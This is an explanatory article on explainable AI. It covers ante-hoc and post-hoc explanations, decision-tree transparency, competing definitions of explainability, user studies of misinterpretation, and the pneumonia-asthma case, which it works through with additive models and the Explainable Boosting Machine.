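# Explainability: how people make sense of AI models through ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations

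## What it means to explain a model, and the two ways of doing it

In artificial intelligence (AI), explainability is the capacity of a person with particular knowledge and a particular purpose to make sense of a model's workings or account for its outputs. An explanation is the material that person uses to do so, such as a formula, a rule, a picture, a set of numbers or a paragraph of prose. The field that studies such explanations is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretable machine learning. Explainability matters because banks, hospitals, employers and courts use models in decisions about people, and many of those models reach their outputs by calculations that no one can follow. Researchers have not settled on one definition of explainability, and some treat it as a property of the system rather than of the person. Like the definition above, however, *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue,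 Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) ties an explanation to a particular audience, context and goal.

### Models and black boxes

A model is a procedure that calculates an output from inputs. The inputs are called features, and a lender's model might use an applicant's income and number of late payments. The output is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a photograph "dog". The model's parameters are numbers that determine how the inputs affect the output. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) give the example of a model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. It multiplies age by one parameter and schooling by another. Training uses data to find good values for the parameters, and a trained model is the procedure with those values filled in. For a model this small, training may take a computer less than a second.

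A neural network is a much larger model, loosely inspired by the brain. It consists of connected nodes, and its main parameters, the weights, represent the strength of the connections (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The network multiplies the input by weights in layer after layer, with other transformations in between. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and a human has no chance of following them all, according to Molnar in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots produce their answers by making these predictions one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

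A black box is a model that an observer can study only through its inputs and outputs. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in naming two sources of this opacity, secrecy and complexity. A company may keep a scoring formula secret even though the staff who wrote it understand it, while a complex model is opaque even to its builders. Rudner and Toner find the term "black box" not quite right for complex models, since researchers understand the mathematics of a neural network and can look up every parameter. But researchers cannot connect those millions or billions of numbers to the things people ask about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog. Transparency, meaning access to a model's parts and computation, therefore removes secrecy but may still leave the model too complex to understand.

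### Following the workings, accounting for the output

The two halves of the definition require different kinds of knowledge. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorts techniques by whether they answer "how does the model work?" or "what else can the model tell me?" Sokol and Flach illustrate a similar difference with a light switch. Knowing that flipping the switch lights the bulb is enough to operate the lamp, and may be all a person needs. Knowing that the switch closes a circuit, and that the current heats a filament, also lets them reason about other circuits.

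People mostly explain their own decisions post hoc. Nobody can examine a colleague's brain to see how they reached a decision, but others still find the colleague's reasons useful. Lipton adds that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. The same concern applies to many explanations of models.

An explanation of a model can be ante-hoc or post-hoc. An ante-hoc explanation comes from the model's own structure, which its designers made readable before training. A model with such a structure is called an interpretable model. Training searches only among readable models, so a suitably informed person can follow how the resulting model turns inputs into outputs. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) warns against equating ante-hoc models with simple ones such as small decision trees.

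A post-hoc explanation comes from an additional procedure run after training. This is convenient because the procedure works on a model that already exists and performs well, but it may not reproduce the calculation the model actually made. The line between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations is blurred in places, but a small example shows the basic difference.

### A worked example

Sokol, in *Defining Explainability*, a set of teaching slides, uses this model:

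f(x) = 0.2 + 0.25x1 + 0.7x4 - 0.2x5 - 0.9x7

Seven features go in, x1 to x7, and three of them have no term in the formula and so no effect. The numbers in front of the others are their coefficients. Take a case in which x1 = 0.4, x4 = 1, x5 = 1/2 and x7 = 1/3. Multiplying each value by its coefficient gives

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 - 0.1 - 0.3 = 0.6

That sum is the ante-hoc explanation, because the arithmetic that produces the prediction also explains it. Anyone can check it by hand. Here x4 raised the output most, adding 0.7, and x7 lowered it most.

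The formula's coefficients are a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour in general. The five numbers in the sum are a local explanation, which describes one output. The two can rank the features differently. x7 has the largest coefficient in absolute value, 0.9, but its value here was only 1/3, so it subtracted only 0.3 from the sum. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that global understanding may matter most for science or for detecting bias, and local understanding for justifying a particular decision, such as a loan refusal. A local explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution, as this sum does, is called a feature attribution.

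How much the sum explains also depends on who reads it. A reader who doesn't know what x4 stands for learns only that something called x4 was large. Sokol and Flach say that a reader needs to know what the coefficients mean, whether the features share a scale, and how correlations among the features affect the interpretation. Even an expert can read too much into a coefficient, because it describes the model rather than the world. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

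If the formula is hidden, an observer can only submit inputs of their choice and read the outputs. The observer starts from the same case, with its output of 0.6, and changes one feature at a time, restoring each before changing the next.

| Change to the input | New output | Change in output | Rate per unit of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.25 |
| x4 from 1 to 0 | -0.1 | -0.7 | 0.7 |
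| x5 from 1/2 to 1 | 0.5 | -0.1 | -0.2 |
| x7 from 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.3 | -0.3 | -0.9 |
| x2 up by 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

This is a good post-hoc explanation because the last column matches the hidden coefficients. The first row also gives a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In this case, if x1 had been 0.8, the output would have been 0.7. If 0.7 were the pass mark for a loan, an applicant might want no further explanation.

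The method is model-agnostic. The observer never looks inside the model, so the same steps would work on a neural network. A model-specific method uses the parts of one kind of model, for instance by searching for the images that most strongly activate a particular node in a neural network.

The outputs in the table are correct, but the rates hold beyond the tested values only if the model is a plain weighted sum. An observer who knew this in advance could reconstruct the whole formula from eight well-chosen queries, one for the starting case and one for each feature. Assuming it without knowing could lead to large errors. If the hidden model also subtracted 0.5 whenever x1 rose above 0.9, every row in the table would stay the same, but an applicant who trusted the pattern and raised x1 to 1 would expect an output of 0.75 and get 0.25. Changing features one at a time also misses any effect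 that appears only when two of them change together.

If the observer then wrote a formula that fitted the tests, that formula would be a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates a complex one, either for all inputs or near a single case. How well it imitates the complex model is separate from how easy it is to read.

### Whether an explanation is true, and whether it helps

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can be convincing without being at all faithful. For example, developers can train a second model on explanations written by people and have it add a paragraph of reasons to each of the first model's outputs. The paragraphs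 will sound right because they imitate human reasons, but nothing guarantees that they match what the first model did. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences.

Not every post-hoc explanation is suspect. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) points out that counterfactuals are truthful about the model's behaviour even though a separate procedure generates them. A plot of how the output changes as one feature varies is also truthful. Both are partial, though, like the table above. Methods that estimate how much every feature contributes in a complex model are riskier because, as Molnar notes, they are themselves a kind of model on top of the first.

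A faithful explanation may still fail to help its reader understand the model, so researchers also need to test understanding. One such test is forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim describe as giving a person an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A person who has Sokol's formula can work out that setting x7 to zero in the example would give 0.9, while a person told only that "x4 mattered most" could not.

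*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies a related test to language models. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same material, then guesses how the model will answer the second question. The predictor guesses again after seeing an explanation of the first answer, and any improvement counts in the explanation's favour. The test compares the two guesses because a good predictor may not need an explanation. Correct prediction is still limited evidence of understanding. Sokol and Flach observe that a person can replicate a process step by step without understanding it.

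### From expert systems to language models

People wanted explanations from AI systems before today's hard-to-explain models existed. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules written by hand. MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections, could list the rules behind a conclusion and show why it had asked for a particular piece of information. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts were more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. As machine learning spread, parameters fitted to data replaced many hand-written rules, so there was often no rule to cite. The *Introduction* to Molnar's textbook dates the sudden growth of the field to around 2015. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. According to *Reporting on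 Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the programme sought models that were easier to explain without much loss of accuracy, and also studied how to convey explanations to users. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), an account of one project in the programme, describes the difficulty of explaining extremely technical systems to people who had not built them. By 2025 Mumuni and Mumuni, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, were surveying both methods for explaining language models and methods that use language models to explain other systems. A language model can also write its own account of how it reached an answer, called a self-explanation, which will usually be fluent whether or not it is faithful.

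### Who wants explanations, and for what

Not every model needs an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention the sorting of mail by postal code, where mistakes have minor consequences, and collision avoidance in aircraft, where people trust the system after long study and practical use. People want explanations when an accuracy score leaves out something they care about. In Lipton's example, an employer wants to hire productive staff but also to choose them ethically and legally, and cannot easily write those aims into the quantity that training optimises.

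Developers want explanations mainly to find faults. Molnar describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but relied on snow in the background. Its test results didn't reveal the problem because the shortcut also worked on the test images. Developers have the time and technical knowledge to use explanations that would confuse most other people.

Professional users, such as doctors or loan officers, usually have to decide on the spot whether to act on a particular prediction. The DARPA project partly recreated this situation in a version of the computer game StarCraft 2. Participants could choose when to let an AI helper play for them. The helper was good at some situations and bad at others, so they had a strong reason to learn which were which. A doctor at a hospital bedside may have only moments to learn this.

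People affected by a decision have other aims. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), they may want to judge the values built into a system, weigh its recommendation or contest its decision. Lipton argues that for people to contest a decision, the explanation must make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be some way to change the decision if those claims turn out to be false.

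*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that financial supervisors generally expect a firm to be able to explain any model it uses for critical activities, so that supervisors can check whether the model's outputs are appropriate and hold the firm to account. Without an explanation, unlawful discrimination or the underpricing of insurance risks may go unnoticed. The paper also cites guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors that the depth of an explanation should vary with its audience. An auditor, for example, needs far more technical detail than a policyholder.

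## Decision trees: who can understand a model that is open to view

An auditor and a policyholder can both see every part of a model, such as a decision tree, and still understand different amounts of it. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about their features. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, an end point that holds the output. Anyone who has the tree can read all of its questions and leaves, so a tree with hundreds of leaves is as transparent as one with four, but it is much harder to understand.

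### A tree with four leaves

Suppose a lender trains a tree on 100 past loans, 45 of which ended in default. The first question, at the root of the tree, is whether the applicant earns less than £30,000 a year. For applicants who do, the next question is whether they have made any late payments. For everyone else, it is whether they have made more than two.

| Leaf | Income | Late payments | Past loans | Output |
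|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below £30,000 | None | 10, all repaid | Approve |
| B | Below £30,000 | One or more | 30, all defaulted | Refuse |
| C | £30,000 or more | Two or fewer | 45, all repaid | Approve |
| D | £30,000 or more | Three or more | 15, all defaulted | Refuse |

Real data would rarely be this tidy. An applicant with an income of £26,000 and one late payment reaches leaf B, and the two answers that led there are a local explanation of the refusal. The whole table is a global explanation, from which a reader can work out the lender's policy: applicants with no late payments are always approved, those with three or more are always refused, and income matters only for those with one or two.

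Even this tree takes some care to read. An applicant with an income of £50,000 and no late payments is approved at leaf C, so the path to approval includes a high income. But the income made no difference, because an applicant with no late payments is also approved on a low income (leaf A). To notice this, the reader has to compare two leaves in different branches.

Readers may also overrate the importance of income because every applicant passes through the root question. One common measure of importance uses Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group of loans give different outcomes. If a share p of the loans defaulted, the impurity is 2p(1 - p). For all 100 loans it is 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. The income question splits them into 40 loans with 30 defaults and 60 loans with 15 defaults. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so the income question removes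 0.12. The two questions about late payments remove the remaining 0.375, since no leaf mixes the two outcomes. Late payments therefore account for about 76% of the total reduction in impurity and income for 24%. A feature can come first because one question about it separates the cases well, and still matter less in total than a feature that appears lower down in several branches.

### A tree with 512 leaves

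Suppose the lender trains a larger tree, with nine questions on every path. The number of branches doubles at each level, so the tree has 2⁹ = 512 leaves and 511 questions. An applicant still answers only nine of them, and a loan officer could trace the path in about a minute.

Questions about the lender's policy are harder to answer. To find out whether the tree ever refuses someone with a clean record, the officer might have to check hundreds of leaves. Checking whether a particular answer changed an applicant's outcome may mean comparing leaves in distant parts of the tree. The officer can see everything needed for both tasks but would probably want a computer to do them.

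### Lipton's three levels

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean some understanding of a model's mechanism, not just access to it. He divides transparency into three levels, and how the two trees rate depends on the level.

A model is simulatable in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the whole model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that a tree's size may grow much faster than the length of a path through it, so there may be two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a prediction. The 512-leaf tree satisfies only the second, because its paths are short but the tree is too large to contemplate at once.

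A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as a question about late payments does. Both of the lender's trees are decomposable. They would not be if their questions were about anonymous features, such as whether "feature 212" exceeds 0.7, no matter how few leaves the trees had.

Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe the training procedure. With a linear model, for example, researchers can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Later authors apply the term to the trained model instead. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use it for a user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) does the same, and gives the example of a model that finds the most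 similar past case and copies its label. The difference matters for the large tree, because a reader can follow its route from input to output and still not know whether retraining on next year's loans would produce a similar tree.

Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable in itself, since a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree that a system with too many simple rules is not simulatable, while a neural network with a single node is. Researchers therefore restrict the size of a tree as well as choosing the type of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

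How large a tree can grow before it becomes too hard to understand depends on the reader. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) accepts this but adds, following Lipton, that readers would stop disagreeing if the size increased by a few orders of magnitude, because human cognition is limited. Sokol and Vogt, in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but add that repeated exposure lets people group items into larger chunks. A loan officer who used a large tree every day might come to see a whole branch as one familiar kind of applicant, which a customer seeing the tree for the first time could not do.

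### Definitions of explainability

Researchers disagree about how much explainability is a property of the model and how much it depends on the person. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the level at which it makes sense to a human observer. They describe explainability as an active characteristic that covers anything the model does to clarify its internal functions. Their formal definition also makes explainability relative to an audience. It consists of the "details and reasons a model gives" so that this audience can readily follow how the model works.

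There is a good case for starting with the model. The same applicant can follow the small tree but not the large one, so the difference must lie in the trees, and a designer can reduce it by removing leaves. The weak point is the word "gives", because somebody has to draw the tree, trace a path or summarise a branch to make it clear. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also accept that linear regression, a weighted sum like the formula in Sokol's example, may need charts for a non-expert audience. The same model can therefore be transparent to one group and need post-hoc explanation for another.

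Other definitions start with the person. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and should use findings from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. According to Sokol and Flach, he adopted a definition by Biran and Cotton, in which explainability is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". By this standard even the large tree does fairly well, because the applicant can read all nine answers that produced the refusal. But the definition covers decisions one at a time, so it leaves out the officer's questions about policy. Sokol and Flach also object to the loose use of "cause", which they would reserve for models of cause and effect. A path through the tree shows what produced the refusal, but not what makes borrowers default.

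A person can also show understanding of a model by predicting its outputs. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt attributes to Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, the view that a model is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs. Researchers can test this directly by forward simulation. For the large tree, though, the result depends on the rules of the test. A loan officer with the diagram and plenty of time could predict every output correctly, but that might show only patience. Without the diagram, the same officer could probably predict the outputs of only the small tree.

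Sokol and Flach build the model and the person into one formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given", and the reasoning produces understanding. With the small tree, the diagram provides the transparency. The reader does the reasoning, using background knowledge of how to navigate a tree and what its features mean. Many readers can't process the structure of a deep tree, so Sokol and Flach would hand the reasoning to an algorithm that searches the tree and returns something short. The 512-leaf tree could therefore become explainable to a customer without being changed. The drawback is that nobody can judge whether a tree is explainable by looking at the tree alone.

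In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) separates two activities that the other definitions combine. Sense-reading means interpreting information one receives, and sense-giving means assigning meaning to information for someone else. Interpretability is then the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model or an account of it. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event or outcome understandable.

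In the lender's case, an analyst reads the large tree and writes the customer a letter, which the customer interprets in light of their own assumptions. If the customer ends up with a false belief, Zhong's distinction helps to determine whether the analyst misread the tree or the customer misread an accurate letter. However, the definition of explainability requires only that the account be intended to help, so a lender could meet it with letters that no customer understands. Zhong acknowledges that giving sense does not guarantee a correct reading, and treats the recipient's understanding as something to evaluate separately.

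Sokol and Flach's formula seems the most useful of these definitions for comparing the two trees, because it shows what the lender could change. The lender can prune the tree, teach the reader or have a computer do part of the reasoning.

### Explanations taken from the tree afterwards

The division between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations is less clear when a computer does the reasoning. The refused applicant in leaf B has an income of £26,000 and one late payment. A program can compare leaf B with leaf A, which branches off from the same question, and report that with no late payments the applicant would have got the loan. It can also compare leaf B with leaf C and report that an income of £30,000 would have been enough. Both are counterfactual explanations. They are post-hoc because the program produces them after training, but they come from the tree's structure, as ante-hoc explanations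 do.

Sokol and Vogt use counterfactuals of this kind to argue that the border between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations is blurred. A transparent model does not produce understanding by itself, because somebody still has to interpret it, and this always happens after training. If a person can interpret the model, a reliable and deterministic algorithm can do so too, and the result can be just as truthful. They conclude that where the information in an explanation comes from matters more than when or how the explanation is produced.

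They call an explanation endogenous if it comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features. Such an explanation is guaranteed to be truthful, even when a separate algorithm retrieves it later. An exogenous explanation comes from a separate explanatory model, such as a surrogate, or uses a different representation of the data. Suppose an outsider who can't see the small tree fits a one-question surrogate to its outputs, and the surrogate refuses anyone who earns less than £30,000. The surrogate matches the tree on leaves B and C, which hold 75 of the 100 past loans, but is wrong about everyone in leaves A and D. A well-paid applicant with four late payments would wrongly conclude from it that they should have got the loan.

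The guarantee for endogenous explanations is limited because the program might truthfully report the counterfactual about income and leave out the one about late payments. The choice can matter a lot to the applicant, who may be able to earn another £4,000 but can't undo a late payment. How programs search for counterfactuals and which ones they should report come up again with credit scoring.

Large models are easier to explain if their parts can be read separately. Sokol and Vogt point out that a reader interested in one group of applicants can ignore most of a large decision tree. Additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, have a similar advantage.

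### How people misread readable models

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still leave its reader with a false belief. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using two online studies of 168 people each. People who worked in schools looked at models that predicted whether a student would fail, and people who worked in property looked at models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees. Some participants also saw explanations of the random forest from SHAP, a post-hoc method of feature attribution. Everyone saw how important each feature was to the model overall.

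When participants then had to name the model's most important feature, they did worst with the decision tree in both studies. Bell and colleagues found that people often chose the feature at the root or one at the bottom of the tree, even though the information on feature importance indicated a different one. Of the 76 people who saw the tree in the housing study, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the house's grade. By contrast, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear regression chose the house's grade. The difference between models was smaller in the education study, where 65 of the 83 people who saw the tree chose the first-year grade, as did most people who saw the other models.

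Participants saw the details of one student or house while answering a question about the model in general, and some tried to name the feature that mattered most in that case instead. Bell and colleagues think this confusion made the scores too low. It may have lowered the tree's scores the most, because a tree diagram encourages people to follow a single case.

A separate task asked participants to predict the model's output. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the interpretable models as a group and the black boxes, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. If explainability means being able to predict outputs, a random forest can apparently be as explainable as a tree. Bell and colleagues compare this to using a television without knowing how it creates the picture. However, this was a light test, because each person made only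 one yes-or-no prediction per model, and even those who saw the black box without SHAP had information on feature importance.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for a different mistake, that of reading into an explanation something it leaves open. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The setting was a home health system that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease. Of the participants, 99 saw explanations of a decision tree and 101 saw those of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Both models were simple enough for the researchers to be sure every explanation was faithful.

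Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself (as a tree diagram or an equation), a chart of feature importance, a counterfactual, and a map of how the output changed as two features varied. For the tree, Xuan and colleagues calculated feature importance from reductions in Gini impurity. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them. For instance, a chart of feature importance shows how much body mass index matters to the model, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk.

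When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Seeing the whole model therefore helped less than seeing a small part of its behaviour in a convenient form.

Participants did best with the counterfactual on statements that the explanation left open, but even then only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer". They most often over-interpreted the two explanations they found easiest to understand, the map and the feature-importance chart. With feature importance and with the model itself, people who over-interpreted the explanation were significantly more confident than people who recognised its limits. The quiz format may account for some of the over-interpretation, since people tend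 to expect a test question to have a definite answer. But a patient who wrongly believes that the feature-importance chart shows the direction of a feature's effect might act on that belief.

### Certifying a model without naming an audience

These results make it hard to certify a model as explainable. If explainability is a property of the model, an inspector can check it from the model file. For example, a rule might allow at most eight leaves and require every feature to be named in plain words. Such a rule is easy to apply and gives the same result every time, but the lender's four-leaf tree would pass it, and some readers would still mistake income for the most important feature.

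If explainability depends on people, the inspector has to decide whose understanding counts and what they should be able to do with the tree. Loan officers might understand a tree that applicants can't, so two inspectors who chose different audiences could reach opposite verdicts on it. People who can predict a tree's outputs might also be unable to spot discrimination in it. The inspector would need to recruit suitable people and test them, and might have to repeat the test whenever retraining changed the tree.

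Leue and colleagues report that both the EU's AI Act and a 2021 transparency standard from the IEEE, an engineering association, recognise a need for explainability standards, but they also cite an analysis that found the Act's provisions too abstract to yield specific measures. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on user studies, notes that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency interchangeably. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and academic researchers who work on language-processing software and found no consensus among them on what explainability means.

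Leue and colleagues propose a compromise that would make certification possible without leaving people out. They define an explanation in terms of a stated context, a goal, and a representative of a target group who has the background knowledge and mental capacity typical of that group. An inspector could then certify the large tree for loan officers who have the diagram and need to check individual refusals. The lender would need separate evidence for its customers.

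## The pneumonia model: checking an additive model by reading it

By reading a model, someone with the right background knowledge can find faults that test results do not reveal. A well-known example involves models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the first attempts in the 1990s, then returns to the problem with a model that a doctor can read curve by curve.

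### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a multi-institution project tested machine learning on medical problems, including predicting deaths from pneumonia. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. This would save money and protect the low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

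The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. Another program in the project had learned a set of readable rules, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors, when asked about this rule, thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. This care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

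The pattern was accurate but dangerous for deciding whom to admit. The data recorded how patients fared with the care they had received, and a hospital that sent asthmatics home as "low risk" would take away the care that had made their risk low. Caruana notes that an insurer could use the same model to set prices, because it only needs to know how many patients will die under the usual treatment.

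The researchers were fairly sure that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that problem, for instance by retraining a network without asthmatic patients, but they worried because they couldn't find out which other patterns needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a researcher could see the coefficient and change it.

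### Curves instead of coefficients

In logistic regression, a numerical feature's effect on the score follows a straight line. This suits some features badly. Body temperature, for example, is dangerous when it is either too low or too high. A generalized additive model, a method from the 1980s, replaces each coefficient with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b0 + sum of fj(xj)

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death, p. The curve fj gives the contribution of feature j at each of its values, and b0 is a constant called the intercept. The link function, g, converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model converts a total score s back into a probability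 by calculating 1/(1 + e^(-s)).

The effect of one feature can depend on another. In the pneumonia data, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest. Adding separate curves for age and cancer cannot produce that pattern. Caruana and colleagues therefore added pairwise terms, fij(xi, xj), which a reader can view as heat maps.

They fitted the curves with boosted trees, a method that Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) explain step by step in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. The training program first gives every case the same score, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. It then fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the score, perhaps 1%, and moves on to the next feature.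 After the last feature it returns to the first, often for thousands of rounds. Since each tree uses only one feature, the program can add all the trees for age together into a single curve, shaped like a staircase with many small steps.

Next the program looks for pairs of features that could explain the remaining errors, and fits the most promising pairs in the same way. Finally, it shifts the curves so that each averages zero over the training data, and adjusts the intercept to compensate. A positive value on a curve then means a higher score than average.

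Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released a fast, free implementation of this method, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), in *InterpretML*. A trained EBM uses each curve as a lookup table. It looks up the patient's value in each table, adds up the contributions and converts the total to a probability.

### Reading the 2015 model

Caruana and colleagues trained their model on one of the datasets from the 1990s. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, and had 46 features, ranging from age and medical history to blood tests and chest X-rays. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

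| Model | Test AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, and one dataset isn't enough to show whether readable models generally match black boxes. Part of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had chosen for each numerical feature, such as ages 55 to 63. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

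The final model had 56 terms, one for each feature and 10 for pairs of features. The age curve is flat at about -0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. It also shows details that a straight line would hide. Risk jumps slightly at 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's insurance or activity. It appears to fall after 100, but few patients were that old. To judge such details, Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 resamples of the data and drew error bars to show how much the curve varied. Above 90, the bars were wide enough that the true risk could be flat. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a paper on models of genetic sequences, similarly recommends finding where any curve changes and checking how many cases support the change.

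The asthma term has only two values, and the model gave patients with asthma the lower one. The model also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these patterns too, but wanted further investigation before changing the terms.

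### Changing the asthma term

A hypothetical 86-year-old patient with asthma illustrates what an edit does. Age adds 0.35 to the patient's log-odds, asthma subtracts 0.20, and the intercept and all the other terms add up to -2.0.

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned, -0.20 | -1.85 | 13.6% |
| Deleted | -1.65 | 16.1% |
| Redrawn as +0.20 | -1.45 | 19.0% |

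If a hospital admitted everyone with a risk above 15%, it would send this patient home using the original model but admit them using either edited model. The edit requires no retraining. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), who edited an EBM that detects storm clouds in satellite images, describe editing as simply changing values in the lookup tables.

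Choosing the new value for the asthma term is harder. Deleting the term would treat asthma as having no effect on risk, although the doctors believed asthmatics were at higher risk without prompt treatment. The data can't show how much higher, because hospitals usually did treat these patients promptly, so the figure of +0.20 would be a doctor's estimate.

The curve is a faithful, ante-hoc explanation of how the model uses asthma, but it doesn't show why the pattern exists. It would look the same if asthma protected the lungs, or if clerks had recorded the diagnosis wrongly. The doctors explained the cause, and the researchers knew that the model would be used to decide admissions rather than to set insurance prices.

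Test results could not have replaced this knowledge. The asthmatic patients in the test set had also received prompt care, so the model scored better for predicting that they would survive, and a correct edit could lower its AUC.

### When features overlap

In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises keeping suspect features in during training and then editing their curves, rather than removing the features from the data. The pneumonia data also included wheezing and chronic lung disease. Without an asthma feature, the model could have attributed some of the effect of asthma care to those features, where a reader would be less likely to recognise it.

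Keeping a feature in the model doesn't guarantee that its curve captures the whole effect. Suppose every patient with asthma used an inhaler, nobody else did, and the data recorded both facts. Contributions of -0.20 for asthma and 0 for the inhaler would give the same predictions as +0.10 and -0.30. In the second version, the asthma curve looks medically sensible and the inhaler curve contains the dangerous pattern. An EBM trains on features in turn, so it would probably divide the effect between the two curves, and deleting the asthma curve would remove only part of the problem.

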